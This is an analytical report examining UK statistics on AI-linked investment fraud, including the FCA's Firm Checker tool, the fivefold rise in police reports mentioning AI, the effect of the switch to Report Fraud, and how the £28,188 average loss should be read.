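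For the exposure figure, *h* and *f*, the shares of exposed and unexposed people who say yes, can't be taken directly from these experiments, because the error rates are for one video and the survey question covered a year. If each judgement were independent, someone who judged five genuine video promotions in a year with a 24% error rate would have a 75% chance of wrongly suspecting at least one, and someone who saw five deepfakes would have a 97% chance of catching at least one. If people were as suspicious in daily life as they are in experiments, many more than 33% would probably have said yes.

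The likely reason they didn't is inattention and forgetting, which matter little in an experiment. Experimenters also usually make participants more suspicious by telling them that some of the material is fake. Both *h* and *f* are therefore probably lower in the survey than video experiments suggest. But *f* is unlikely to be close to zero, since even people who are concentrating mistake a quarter of genuine videos for fakes.

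Confidence may also explain part of the age difference in exposure. If 74% of under-35s and 62% of all adults say they could identify an AI scam, the figure for people aged 35 and over must be about 57%. People who are confident they can spot AI may be quicker to decide that an odd-looking advert is AI-made and to say so in a survey, whether or not they are right. The experiments don't show whether younger people's extra confidence is justified, because none compared people under 35 with people over 65.

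### How Firm Checker works

Checking a firm is easier than judging whether a video is genuine. Firm Checker shows a firm's authorisation, permissions and real contact details, and lists firms that the FCA knows to be operating without authorisation. The information comes from the Financial Services Register, the FCA's full record of authorised firms, which remains available. According to Baxter, in *Regulator soft launches £2.5m firm checker tool to help protect consumers*, the new tool uses simpler language and leaves out firms that don't matter to consumers.

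How much protection the tool gives depends on the type of fraud and on how carefully the person uses it.

| Type of fraud | What a careful check would reveal | How it can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that criminals invented | The firm isn't authorised, and there may be a warning about it | The person takes the lack of a warning as a good sign |
| A clone, in which criminals use a real firm's name | The telephone number or website doesn't match the real firm's | The person sees that the firm is authorised and stops there |
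| A firm that offers a service outside its permission | The permission doesn't cover the service | The person doesn't look at the permission |
| A real firm used as a decoy before the victim moves to another business | Nothing wrong with the first firm | The person doesn't check the second business |
| Fraud by an authorised firm | Nothing | The firm passes every check |

For an invented firm, the lack of authorisation matters more than whether the FCA has warned about it. The FCA issued 2,329 warnings about unauthorised or potentially fraudulent firms and individuals in 2025, up from 2,240 in 2024, but it can't warn about a name it hasn't come across. Sproson describes how scam firms often disappear and come back under another name, so a new one may have no warning for a while. It also won't be authorised, which is reason enough not to pay it.

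Clones are more dangerous for people who check carelessly. The victim looks up the name, finds a respectable firm and feels safer than before. A commentator in Financial Reporter's *FCA launches new Firm Checker tool to tackle financial fraud* warned of this false sense of security. People can avoid this by contacting the firm using the details on Firm Checker, never those in the advert or message. If the real firm does not recognise the offer, it is a fraud.

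The same article includes the objection that scammers often use registered firms as decoys. For example, a victim might open an account with a legitimate cryptocurrency exchange and then send the money on to a fake trading platform. Checking the exchange doesn't help, because the fraud happens at the next step.

Fraud by authorised firms is presumably rarer, but the FCA takes the possibility seriously. Its *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026) describes 17 short-notice supervisory visits to firms the FCA suspected of investment fraud, and efforts to keep organised criminals from exploiting regulated status. Criminals also pose as the FCA, which received almost 5,000 reports of such scams in the first half of 2025, some involving recovery fraud.

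These weaknesses have little to do with AI. A better deepfake makes an advert more persuasive, but it doesn't get an invented firm authorised or change the telephone number on the FCA's website. The main advantage of checking the firm over trying to spot fakes is that checking will be just as useful when nobody can tell a fake video from a real one.

### Saying one would check, and doing it

The survey found that 38% of under-35s and 73% of over-65s would check that a firm is authorised before investing. Under-35s are also more confident in spotting AI scams, which could mean that confidence makes people less careful. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* offers some support for this, citing research that links overconfidence with less checking of outside sources. Hashmi and colleagues think the link is plausible but did not measure whether people look for other evidence.

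Age could produce the same pattern even if confidence has no effect. Older people tend to have more money to lose, and may have heard years of warnings about pension scams. Younger people may mostly invest through well-known apps and see no need to look them up. The FCA presumably has the data to test the confidence explanation by comparing confident and unconfident people of the same age. The published figures only show that at least 36% of under-35s think they could spot an AI scam but didn't say they would check the firm.

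These answers are all about a hypothetical investment, and people answering a survey about scams have good reason to present themselves as careful. If half of those who say they would check the firm actually did, the true figures would be 19% for young people and about 37% for over-65s. The gap would then be 18 points instead of 35, and most over-65s would be investing without checking.

The usage data are too crude to show how many people follow through. The FCA estimates that people have used Firm Checker over 1.9 million times since January 2025. If every use were by a different person, that would be about 3.5% of UK adults, far below 73%. But most adults don't choose a new investment firm in a given year, and some will have checked the Register instead. A fair test would need the number of people who paid a firm for the first time and the share of them who had looked it up.

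The tool does seem to help some people. The FCA advertised it in January 2026 and afterwards estimated that it was protecting about 694 consumers a week, up from 464. That would be about 36,000 people a year. In a July 2026 release, the FCA attributed this protection to the warning messages about firms. The estimate depends on how many people who saw a warning would otherwise have paid, which is very hard to know. With a 49% rise, the figures are better evidence that advertising brings in more users than of how many frauds the tool prevents.

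The advertising campaign included a fake cash machine at Waterloo station. The FCA argued in *Emil the Seal hijacks Waterloo station to warn commuters about investment scams* that people must be skipping the check, because 72% of adults say they usually reject unsolicited investment offers, yet around 700,000 fell victim to investment scams in a year. The conclusion may be right, but it doesn't follow from those numbers, because the victims are little more than 1% of adults and could all belong to the 28% who don't say they usually reject such offers.

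Pressure is a better reason to doubt that people will check when it matters. In another FCA survey, reported in Professional Adviser's *Brits better at spotting horror movie warning signs than investment red flags* (2026), only 36% of people who own or are considering investments said a "last chance to buy" offer would make them more cautious. Scammers can apply this kind of pressure for weeks. Lewis told LBC about a victim whose supposed adviser spent two hours with them three times a week, which no legitimate company could afford to do. After that much contact, the victim may feel that looking up the firm would insult a friend.

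### Young investors and AI tools

Some young investors may not check a firm because they think they are already protected. In its July 2026 survey of 666 current and would-be investors aged 18 to 40, the FCA found that 56% trusted AI tools, 44% wrongly believed AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly thought they could get compensation if AI advice went wrong. The FCA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, although it would probably regulate a tool built specifically to give financial advice. Charlotte Hill, a partner at the law firm Katten, said the danger lies in assuming that AI's answers carry the same safeguards as an authorised firm's advice, rather than in using AI.

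The same people gave much more cautious answers to other questions. Of them, 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information, and 86% understood the need to check the sources it cites. Yet 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on what an AI tool tells them. At least 11% must therefore have known that AI can be wrong and still thought it was fine to rely on it alone.

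The 86% is far higher than the 38% of under-35s in the November survey who would check a firm's authorisation, but the 86% comes from a different group, investors and would-be investors up to the age of 40, and from a different question. Agreeing that sources need checking is easier than saying one would look up a firm, and a person can check a chatbot's sources without finding out whether the firm they lead to is authorised. Some young investors may ask a chatbot whether a firm is genuine and count that as a check. The chatbot might give the right answer, but it could also rely on the scammers' website or miss a warning the FCA issued that morning.

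## The nearly 400% rise in reports that mention AI

Some people who neither recognise a fake nor check the firm lose money, and a few of them tell the police they think AI was involved. Report Fraud received 193 such reports in 2024/25 and 956 in 2025/26, almost five times as many. That is a rise of 395%, so "nearly 400%" is correct, though a reader could easily take it to mean four times as many, which would be a rise of 300%.

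An "AI-mention report" is one in which the victim says or suspects that criminals used AI. The police counted 763 more of them in 2025/26 than in the year before, or about 15 more a week across England, Wales and Northern Ireland. This doesn't necessarily mean that criminals used AI five times as often, because the count would also rise if more fraud victims went to the police, if more of them suspected AI, or if the police got better at recording what victims told them.

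### Investment fraud or all fraud

Both counts appeared on 3 September 2026 in a police release that accompanied the City of London Police's *Report Fraud Annual Assessment*, which covers fraud and cyber crime. The assessment is the first under the Report Fraud name. Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud and the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau, and the bureau had its own annual assessment for 2024/25.

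In the version Actuarial Post published, the FCA's November release described the reports that mention AI as reports of investment fraud. According to the Report Fraud release, investment fraud accounts for "the largest proportion" of them, but not all.

These descriptions can't both be right. The numbers are identical, so the FCA's description is right only if every report that mentions AI is about investment fraud, and then investment fraud would be the only category, not the largest. The police also describe reports that mention AI but don't sound like investment fraud, from victims who believe criminals used cloned voices to get past telephone banking security. The average loss also suggests that the reports include other kinds of fraud. Losses of £9.6 million across 956 reports come to about £10,000 each, far below the £28,188 average for investment fraud, although investment frauds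 that use AI might take less from each victim.

The police wording therefore supports the wider reading, in which 956 is the total for every type of fraud. The total may also include some cyber crime, such as hacking, because Report Fraud takes reports of that too. The FCA would be right if police analysts had counted only investment fraud and the press office then described the result too broadly. That is possible but less likely, since the release gives the total first and later identifies investment fraud as the largest part of it.

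Even as the largest category, investment fraud may account for less than half of the reports that mention AI. If victims mentioned AI in five types of fraud, investment fraud could be the largest with just over a fifth of the reports. The number of investment fraud reports that mentioned AI in 2025/26 could plausibly be anywhere from a few hundred to more than 900.

The growth rate for investment fraud is also uncertain because it depends on investment fraud's share of the total in both years. The shares in this table are invented.

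| Investment fraud's share in 2024/25 | Share in 2025/26 | Investment fraud reports mentioning AI, 2024/25 | Same, 2025/26 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 116 | 574 | 395% |
| 40% | 70% | 77 | 669 | 767% |
| 80% | 50% | 154 | 478 | 210% |

If the total covers all fraud, the FCA's "nearly 400%" for investment fraud holds only if investment fraud's share of the total stayed about the same. The number of reports more than triples even in the last row, so the mistake over scope probably doesn't make a small rise look large. But it does make 956 the wrong figure to quote for AI investment scams reported to the police.

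### Incidents, reports and suspicions

A report is somebody's account of a crime, so the number of reports can differ from the number of incidents. A couple who lose their joint savings might file two reports about one fraud, while another victim might file one report about twenty payments. Criminals can also use one deepfake advert to defraud hundreds of people, so a few active groups could be behind much of a total as small as 956.

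Alexander Martin explains in The Record's *UK account-hack losses surge as new reporting system exposes hidden cases* that the police may also record a hack and a fraud separately even when they belong to the same incident. If criminals take over someone's email account and use it to trick them, the victim may report only the fraud because they never learn about the hack. Similarly, a victim may know that their money has gone but not that the criminals used AI to make the video that deceived them.

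The reports also lag behind the crimes. The annual assessment covers reports submitted during 2025/26, whenever the fraud took place. Many investment fraud victims discover the fraud only when they check on their money, according to the City of London Police. Someone who paid a fake platform in January 2025, then tried to withdraw and reported the fraud in June, would add to the 2025/26 count, although the crime took place in 2024/25. Some of the rise may therefore reflect AI-assisted fraud from the year before.

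The police wrote that victims "identified" AI, while the FCA wrote more carefully of "suspected" use. Few victims can establish how criminals made a video or a voice. They may have read a warning about that particular advert, which is decent evidence, or they may have decided afterwards that the presenter's mouth moved strangely. Some will be wrong, and others will have watched a deepfake without suspecting it. The FBI made a similar point about its own, much larger count when it said that its AI figures could be too low.

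### How a report gets into the count

The police release doesn't explain how anyone decided which reports mentioned AI. The reporting form might include a question about it, an analyst might read each account, or a computer might search the text for certain words. Each method would produce a different total from the same victims.

A question on the form would probably give the highest number, because it would prompt people who wouldn't otherwise have thought of AI. Analysts reading the reports would be more selective, but this would take a lot of work, since there are tens of thousands of investment fraud reports alone, and two analysts might disagree about a vague account.

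Other police forces have used text searches. Dorset Police had no marker for crimes involving AI, so when someone requested monthly figures, a member of staff searched the notes for keywords. The requester had suggested "AI", "artificial intelligence", "deep fake" and "deepfake". The staff member put a space on each side of "AI" to avoid finding the letters inside words that many fraud victims use, such as "paid", "said" and "email". But a search that requires both spaces misses "AI-generated" and any sentence that ends with "AI".

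The Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) also had to search its records for AI after the event. When asked whether such reports had increased, it relied on a text search of its call-handling software and cited 48 entries (PSNI, *Generative AI*, 2026). That software logs calls to the police, so the number isn't comparable with the Report Fraud count.

Reports about fake "AI trading" products, such as the "Quantum AI" scheme in the fake Martin Lewis videos, are hard to classify by keyword search. A victim who writes "I put £250 into an AI trading bot" has mentioned AI, so a simple search would count the report. But the criminals may have used only a website and a telephone, and an analyst asking whether AI was a factor in the deception might exclude the report.

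For the growth rate, which method the police used matters less than whether they used it for both years. If analysts searched both years' reports together in the summer of 2026, the search itself wouldn't create a rise. If the 193 came from the old bureau's analysis and the 956 from the new service's, different people with different tools may have produced the two numbers. And if the new form has a question about AI that the old one lacked, much of the rise could come from that question.

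### Chance and the small base

The police counted all the reports they received, so there is no sampling error of the kind that affects the FCA's survey. Counts still vary from year to year by luck. If victims file reports independently and at a steady rate, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between the two years is:

√(1/193 + 1/956) ≈ 0.079

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% range of 324% to 478% for the rise. The reports aren't fully independent, because one successful advert can prompt many of them. If this clustering doubled the standard error, the range would widen to between 264% and 575%, which is still far above zero, so luck can't explain the rise.

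The small starting number is more important. In 2024/25 the police received fewer than four AI-mention reports a week. From such a low base, a rise of several hundred per cent needs only a few hundred more people to mention AI. By comparison, 34,673 people reported investment fraud in 2025. Even if all 956 AI-mention reports were about investment fraud, they would make up only 2.8% of that number. (The periods differ by three months, since one is a calendar year and the other a financial year, but this can't change the share much.)

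On the same generous assumption, the 193 reports were about 0.7% of the investment fraud reports of 2024, so the share of victims who mention AI rose by about two percentage points. This sounds much less dramatic than 395%. It might also have happened without a fivefold growth in AI fraud, since it only required two more victims in every hundred to mention AI and the police to record it.

The low share of reports that mention AI isn't evidence that AI is rare in investment fraud. The share would be just as low if criminals used AI in a third of cases and more than nine in ten of those victims didn't notice or didn't mention it.

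### More fraud reports of every kind

Investment fraud reports rose by 31% in 2025, according to the City of London Police. If victims had mentioned AI at the same rate as before, the number of reports mentioning it would have risen from 193 to about 253, which accounts for 60 of the 763 extra reports, or 8%. AI mentions rose nearly fourfold relative to the number of investment fraud reports (4.95 ÷ 1.31 = 3.78).

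The 31% rise in investment fraud reports is slightly uncertain. In an earlier release, the City of London Police put the 2024 total at 25,843, which would make the rise 34%. A 31% rise would require a 2024 total of about 26,500. Perhaps the police added or reclassified some reports after publishing the first total. The difference hardly affects the analysis of reports that mention AI, because 34% growth would account for only six more of them than 31% growth.

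Reports of investment fraud fell by 7% in 2024, so some of the growth in 2025 was a recovery from a low year. There were about 25% more reports in 2025 than in 2023.

The police said the increase in 2025 was "not solely due to rising levels of fraud" and also reflected when victims realise they have been deceived. Reports began to rise in March and peaked in July and September, when many people review their investments. The timing of these reviews explains the peaks well but the growth from 2024 to 2025 poorly, because people presumably review their investments every year. It could explain the growth only if more people did so in 2025, which is possible given that the police also mentioned unstable markets.

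The Crime Survey for England and Wales, from the national statistics office (ONS), provides a check that includes crimes people never reported to the police. Its interviewers ask people whether they have experienced crimes. The survey found 31% more fraud in the year to March 2025 than in the year before. The match with the police's 31% is a coincidence. The survey figure covers all fraud against individuals, and most of the growth came from bank and credit account fraud. Consumer and retail fraud contributed less.

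The year to March 2025 is 2024/25, the base year for the AI count, so that growth came before the rise in AI mentions. The estimate for the year to September 2025 was similar, so fraud as a whole doesn't seem to have grown much in the first half of 2025/26. Investment fraud could still have grown, because it is too small a part of the survey total to change it much.

### More AI in fraud, or more suspicion of it

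Criminals probably did use AI more. The National Assessment Centre judged it likely that the fraud threat to people and businesses in the UK grew between 2023 and 2025, and reported that criminals increasingly use generative AI. The trend extends beyond investment fraud. In City of London Police's *Romance fraud costs UK victims £102 million as cases rise sharply*, investigators describe growing use of AI-generated images and messages to make fake identities more convincing. Video and voice tools also became cheaper and better during these two years, and criminals are unlikely to have ignored them.

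However, nobody has turned this into a growth rate. Official assessments describe only a direction, and they draw partly on what victims report. If police officers see more victims mentioning AI and infer that AI fraud is growing, their conclusion doesn't independently support the victims' reports. The adverts and recordings themselves would be better evidence. Investigators could take a random sample of cases from each year and have specialists examine the surviving material, whether or not the victim mentioned AI.

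Victims also had more reason to suspect AI, because by 2025/26 banks, the police, the FCA and Martin Lewis regularly warned about deepfake adverts. The victim in the police case learned from warnings that AI was involved, and a person defrauded by an identical video two years earlier might have found none. Some people may also find it less embarrassing to say that a perfect imitation fooled them than that they believed an absurd promise.

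A hypothetical example shows how growing suspicion among victims could explain the increase even if the share of frauds involving AI stayed the same. Suppose criminals used AI in 20% of the investment frauds reported in each year, or about 5,300 cases in 2024 and 6,900 in 2025. If every report that mentioned AI came from one of these cases, the share of victims who noticed the AI and mentioned it would only have to rise from just under 4% to 14% to produce the whole increase.

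The rise may instead reflect growth in AI-assisted fraud. If victims were as likely to notice and mention AI in both years, and the police recorded it in the same way, AI's share of fraud must have nearly quadrupled. Victims might also have become worse at noticing AI. EC1 Echo's *Londoners disproportionately targeted by online fraudsters* reports that officials told a London Assembly committee in March 2026 that AI keeps criminals a step ahead of public awareness. If that gap widened during the year, AI-assisted fraud grew faster than the reports did.

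The fivefold rise could therefore reflect a surge in AI fraud or in talk about it. Both probably happened, since more fakes lead to more warnings, which lead more victims to suspect a fake.

### The move from Action Fraud to Report Fraud

The reporting system changed two-thirds of the way through 2025/26. Gwent PCC's *New Report Fraud service launched to tackle cyber crime and fraud* (2025), a notice of 4 December 2025 from the local police and crime commissioner's office, lists a new contact centre, reporting tool, analysis system and victim support service. The City of London Police announced the full public launch on 20 January 2026, in a statement reprinted as Expert Witness' *Report Fraud launches* (2026). According to FastBull, a national advertising campaign on radio and social media had begun the day before, with the slogan "Every Report Counts".

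Action Fraud therefore took all reports in 2024/25, but only those from about the first eight months of 2025/26, with the new service covering the last four. The change could have raised the AI count in several ways. The advertising may have brought in victims who would otherwise not have reported. The new form may give victims more room to describe what happened, including any deepfake. The new analysis system may find mentions of AI that the old one missed.

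Reports of account hacking, where criminals break into someone's email, social media or other online account, show how large such an effect can be. The number of victims who reported losing money this way rose 929%, from 226 to 2,325. According to The Record, 92% of the 2025/26 reports fell in the second half of the financial year, which includes the changeover. The police warned that this made comparison with the previous year harder, because some of the increase came from identifying and recording more incidents, not necessarily more crime.

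Other counts moved very differently in the same year. Cyber-dependent crime, the broad category in the third row of the table, covers offences such as hacking and malware that can't happen without computers. Its starting figure comes from *What is the future for fraud and cybercrime, and Report Fraud Alert?* (Kennedy and Mellor, 2026), a presentation about the new service.

| Reports to Action Fraud and Report Fraud | 2024/25 | 2025/26 | Change |
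|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning AI | 193 | 956 | +395% |
| Account hacking with a financial loss | 226 | 2,325 | +929% |
| All cyber-dependent crime | 48,314 | 64,608 | +34% |
| Ransomware | 430 | 323 | −25% |

The second and third rows probably differ because many hacking victims already came forward under Action Fraud, but the new system was much better at recording whether they had lost money. Account hacking makes up more than two-thirds of cyber-dependent crime, with 44,355 reports in 2025/26, so if the number of people reporting hacks had risen tenfold, the total would have risen by far more than 34%.

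That makes account hacking a close parallel for AI. Financial loss is one detail in a hacking report, as suspected AI is in a fraud report, and a new form or method of analysis can multiply the number of reports that include such a detail while the total grows slowly. Both counts also started at around 200, so small changes in recording produce large percentage changes.

The new system, Report Fraud, operated for the last 118 days of the financial year, which allows a rough test of whether it could have caused the whole rise in reports that mention AI. If these reports had continued at the 2024/25 rate until 4 December, there would have been about 131 by then, leaving 825 for the rest of the year. The daily rate would have had to increase about thirteenfold.

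A jump that large would be hard to believe in most statistics, though reports of account hacking may have jumped by even more. About 186 of the 2,325 account hacking reports with a loss came in the first half of the year. If the daily rate stayed the same until the changeover, it must then have risen about seventeenfold. The new system could therefore in principle account for the whole rise in AI mentions, but it more plausibly accounts for part of it. For example, if reports mentioning AI had already doubled before December, the new system would have needed to raise the rate only five- or sixfold.

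There are also reasons to think that the new service had less effect on the number of reports that mention AI. Ransomware reports fell by a quarter after the same change, although the police said that victims can report ransomware in several other places and that the fall may reflect underreporting. Most of the growth in investment fraud reports came before the new service began, with peaks in July and September 2025. It also isn't known whether the new form asks about AI.

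In their September release, the police gave no warning about comparing the AI counts. They said the growth in AI-related losses demonstrated "how criminals are increasingly exploiting new technology", and did not mention the new reporting system as a possible cause. They may have had good reason to think that the new system affected the account hacking count but not the AI count, but they didn't give one in the release. Both counts should be treated with the same caution until somebody shows otherwise.

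Monthly figures would largely settle how much the new service contributed to the rise. A steady climb from April 2025 would suggest that it played a small part, while a sudden jump in December would suggest a large one. Next year's assessment will be of limited help, because it will compare a full year of Report Fraud with a year that was mostly Action Fraud. The first comparison between two full financial years of the new service will be between 2026/27 and 2027/28.

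### How the explanations combine

The effects of these explanations multiply, so several modest changes can together produce a fivefold rise. Mistaken suspicions aside, the number of reports that mention AI is the number of fraud reports, times the share in which criminals used AI, times the share of those victims who notice the AI and say so, times the share of their mentions that the police pick up. The table shows three ways to get from 193 to about 956. Only the 1.31 comes from police figures, and it is the growth in investment fraud, used here for all fraud.

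| What changed most | Fraud reports | Share using AI | Share of victims who mention it | Share the police pick up | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals' use of AI | × 1.31 | × 3.78 | × 1 | × 1 | × 4.95 |
| All three AI factors equally | × 1.31 | × 1.56 | × 1.56 | × 1.56 | × 4.97 |
| Police recording | × 1.31 | × 1.10 | × 1.20 | × 2.86 | × 4.95 |

In the middle row, AI's share of fraud rises by 56% and the number of reported frauds that used AI roughly doubles. That would still be a serious increase, but less than half the headline increase. In the bottom row, the number of reported frauds that used AI rises by 44%, mostly because total fraud rises.

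The middle row is probably closer to the truth than the top one, because the top row is right only if neither victims nor the police got better at noticing AI in a year when warnings multiplied and the police replaced their reporting system. But the size of each factor is a guess, and the published counts are consistent with anything from slight to more than fourfold growth in AI-assisted fraud.

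### What the headlines said

Each retelling moved the figure a little further from what the police had counted.

| Where | Wording | Difference from the police count |
|---|---|---|
| Police release, September | "Reports where victims identified AI as a factor" | None, though "identified" is a strong word for a victim's belief |
| FCA release, November | "reports of investment fraud to Report Fraud that mention suspected use of AI" | Limits the count to investment fraud |
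| FCA headline | "as AI scams rise" | Turns reports into scams |
| Investment Week headline | "AI investment scams rise nearly 400%" | Turns reports into scams, drops the suspicion and limits the count to investment fraud |
| Investment Week summary | "scams involving AI have risen by almost 400% in a year" | Turns reports into scams and drops the suspicion |

Trade coverage in September stayed closer to the police's wording. Sims, in Security Matters, kept their phrase about victims identifying AI as a factor. By November most readers were getting the number from the FCA, whose sentence had already narrowed the scope, and the press then shortened that sentence.

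The FCA headline is the easiest to defend, because it gives no number and AI scams very probably did rise. Investment Week's headline, "AI investment scams rise nearly 400%", presents the growth in victims' reports to the police that mention AI as growth in the crime itself. The article's summary makes the same mistake, although it leaves out the word "investment" and so happens to match the scope of the police figure.

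Headline writers have little space, but "AI fraud reports up fivefold" is shorter and much closer to what the police counted.

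## The average loss of £28,188

The FCA said in the release that Actuarial Post carried that investment fraud victims in general lost an average of £28,188 in 2025/26. At most about 3% of investment fraud reports mention AI, so the average mostly reflects reports that don't mention it.

Professional Adviser made the figure easier to mistake for the cost of an AI scam. The social media preview for its article on AI scams reads "Fraud victims lose £28,000 on average", which also omits the word "investment". According to Which?, the average is just over £2,300 a case across all scams in which criminals trick someone into making a bank transfer.

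### Mean and median

The FCA didn't specify the type of average, but £28,188 is almost certainly a mean, the total losses divided by the number of victims. The police averages for earlier periods are also means. A mean can differ greatly from what most victims lose.

Suppose ten people fall for investment scams. Nine of them lose £5,000 each and the tenth loses £236,880. Together they lose £281,880, so the mean is £28,188, but the median, the midpoint when the losses are ranked by size, is £5,000. Nobody in the group loses close to the mean. If the tenth person lost £2 million instead, the mean would rise above £200,000 and the median would still be £5,000.

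Multiplying the mean by the number of victims gives the total amount stolen, which can help a government department, for example, decide how much to spend on prevention. But the mean is a poor guide to what one victim is likely to lose.

In its April 2024 release on investment fraud, the City of London Police mentioned a victim who lost £11.9 million. That was 2% of all investment fraud losses reported between January 2023 and January 2024, and as much as 2,380 people would lose at £5,000 each. Without this victim, the average loss for the period would have been about £490 lower, while the median would not have noticeably changed.

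Neither the FCA nor the police gave a median in their releases. There are several for the United States, and they differ a lot:

| Who collected the reports | Type of fraud | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation, 2025 | Investment and cryptocurrency scams | $5,000 |
| Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, 2024 | Investment scams | About $9,000 |
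| Fraud.org, a consumer website, 2025 | Cryptocurrency and investment schemes | $30,000 |

The figures come from Greenwich Free Press' *BBB Report Highlights Riskiest Scams and Growing Fraud Trends*, Make Cents Make Sense's *How Scammers Take Your Money* and *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*. The sixfold range probably reflects differences in who reports to each organisation more than differences in the scams. The Federal Trade Commission's figure is probably the best of the three for comparison, because the commission is a national agency that takes reports of every kind of fraud. At 2024 exchange rates, $9,000 was about £7,000, a quarter of the FCA's average.

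A rough calculation points to a similar median for the UK. Amounts that range from a few hundred pounds to several million often follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the amounts form a bell curve. The median is then:

median = mean × e^(−σ²/2)

Here σ measures how spread out the losses are. For a mean of £28,188, three values of σ give these results:

| σ | About two-thirds of losses are within this factor of the median | Median loss | Victims who lose less than the mean |
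|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.7 | £17,100 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | £9,200 | 77% |
| 2.0 | 7.4 | £3,800 | 84% |

The £11.9 million loss is some evidence of which row is closest. Given the number of victims and the average loss in the 2023 data, a loss that large would occur about once in two years if σ were 2, once in 70 years if σ were 1.5, and practically never if σ were 1. This favours a median of a few thousand pounds. But it is a single case, and the largest losses may not follow the same curve as the rest, so a UK median of £10,000 is also quite possible.

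### What the police divide by

The FCA didn't publish the total losses or the number of victims used to calculate the £28,188 average, and neither figure is in the police release on the annual assessment. If there were as many victims as in calendar year 2025, the total would be about £977 million.

The number of victims depends on whether the police include people who reported an investment fraud but lost nothing, for example because they became suspicious before paying. Including them can greatly lower the average loss. In 2024, the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime, of which 256,256 involved a loss, and put the average loss at $19,372 (Insurance Journal, 2025). The total loss was $16.6 billion (ASIS International, 2026). Dividing this by all the complaints gives about $19,300, so the FBI's average evidently includes people who lost nothing. Among complaints with a loss,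 the average was about $65,000.

The same test works for earlier UK figures, because the police published total losses and numbers of reports. Where they also published an average loss, dividing the total by the average gives the number of victims they must have counted.

| Period | Total losses | Reports | Stated average | Total divided by reports | Victims implied by the stated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
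| January 2023 to January 2024 | £612.2m | 30,130 | £25,110 | £20,319 | 24,381 (81% of reports) |
| 2024 | £649.1m | 25,843 | Not given | £25,116 | Unknown |
| 2025 | £879.8m | 34,673 | £25,612 | £25,374 | 34,351 (99% of reports) |
| 2025/26 | Not given | Not given | £28,188 | Unknown | Unknown |

For the period from January 2023, the police seem to have left out about one report in five, probably those with no loss. In the American data from the Federal Trade Commission and the Better Business Bureau, nearly 80% of people who reported an investment scam had lost money, which is close to the 81% in the table.

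In 2025 the stated average was only £238 higher than the total loss of £879.8 million divided by the 34,673 reports. Leaving about 320 reports, or 1%, out of the count would explain the gap. Rounding in the total would not, since it could change the average by only a pound or two. Some people may also have filed more than one report. The City of London Police wrote that 34,673 "people" reported investment fraud, but Northamptonshire Police (2026) gave the same number as "reports", and 34,351 people could have filed 34,673 reports. Another possibility is that the police took the total and the count from the database on different days.

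The 320 are unlikely to be all the reports without a loss, because that would mean the share of such reports fell from 19% to 1% in two years. The 2025 average therefore probably includes several thousand people who lost nothing, unless the police had already removed them from the 34,673. If a fifth of the reports had no loss, the people who lost money lost about £31,700 on average.

The £28,188 could have been calculated by either method. The FCA described it as the average for "victims". The police used that word for the 2023 figure, which apparently excluded people who lost nothing, but used "per person" for the 2025 figure, which apparently included them.

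### Whether the average is rising

The stated averages of £25,110, £25,612 and £28,188 can't be read as a slow climb followed by a jump, because the police seem to have changed what they divided by.

The figures for 2023 and 2024 are a good example. Someone who sets the stated £25,110 beside the £25,116 for 2024 would conclude that the average loss didn't change. But the City of London Police reported that in 2024 the number of reports fell by 7% while losses rose by 13%. Working backwards, there were about 27,800 reports and £574 million of losses in 2023, or £20,700 per report. The average per report therefore rose by more than a fifth in 2024. (These 2023 totals are smaller than the ones in the table, which apparently cover thirteen months.)

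The average loss per report rose by only 1% in 2025, so the large increase in total losses that year came almost entirely from a rise in the number of reports.

The latest rise, from £25,612 to £28,188, is 10%, which is surprisingly large because the two periods overlap by nine months. The 2025/26 figure only replaces January to March 2025 with January to March 2026. If each quarter had about the same number of victims, people who reported in early 2026 must have lost about £10,300 more on average than those who reported a year earlier. That would require close to £90 million in extra losses in that quarter, or seven to eight times the £11.9 million case.

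A change of method would explain the higher average more easily. Leaving out one report in eleven because it had no loss would raise the average from £25,612 to about £28,188. Report Fraud's new system may also record losses differently from Action Fraud's. Alternatively, losses may really have grown, or the police may have added late information about large cases. The total loss and the number of victims for 2025/26 would show which explanation is right.

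The comparison with 2024 is even less certain. If a fifth of the 2024 reports involved no loss, as in the year before, people who lost money lost about £31,000 on average. The average loss may therefore have fallen to £28,188 since 2024, if the FCA's figure also excludes people who lost nothing.

### Losses linked to AI

The City of London Police published a separate total loss for the reports in which victims identified AI as a factor. This total rose eightfold in a year, faster than the number of reports, so the average loss also rose.

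| Reports mentioning AI | 2024/25 | 2025/26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | 193 | 956 | × 4.95 |
| Reported losses | £1.2m | £9.6m | × 8 |
| Losses per report | About £6,200 | About £10,000 | × 1.6 |

Even if all of the £9.6 million was lost to investment fraud, it would be only about 1% of the £879.8 million that people reported losing to it in 2025. Reports that mention AI are too few, and their losses too small, to affect the £28,188 average much. Without them, it would be at most about £500 higher.

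The average loss of £10,000 per report is little more than a third of £28,188, but the two averages cover different groups, and the police figures don't allow a fair comparison. Scams using AI may still take less from each victim, perhaps because a mass-produced deepfake advert attracts many people with small sums to invest.

The AI reports probably include several types of fraud, many of which involve smaller sums than investment fraud. Suppose half of the 956 reports were about investment fraud and the rest had an average loss of £2,000. The investment frauds would then account for £8.6 million, or about £18,100 each. If a fifth of those reports involved no loss, the average among people who did lose money would be £22,600. These two adjustments would close most of the gap, although the percentages are invented.

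In the extreme case, 341 investment frauds with an average loss of £28,188 would account for the whole £9.6 million, and the other 615 reports would involve no losses. That is very unlikely, but investment fraud would then make up just over a third of the reports and could still be the largest category.

People who mention AI may also have lost less because they noticed it. Someone who sees a warning about the deepfake after a small first payment can stop there and will probably mention AI to the police. A victim who never finds out keeps paying and eventually reports a much larger loss, but describes only a trading platform that wouldn't return their money. AI would be part of both frauds, but the AI total would include only the smaller loss.

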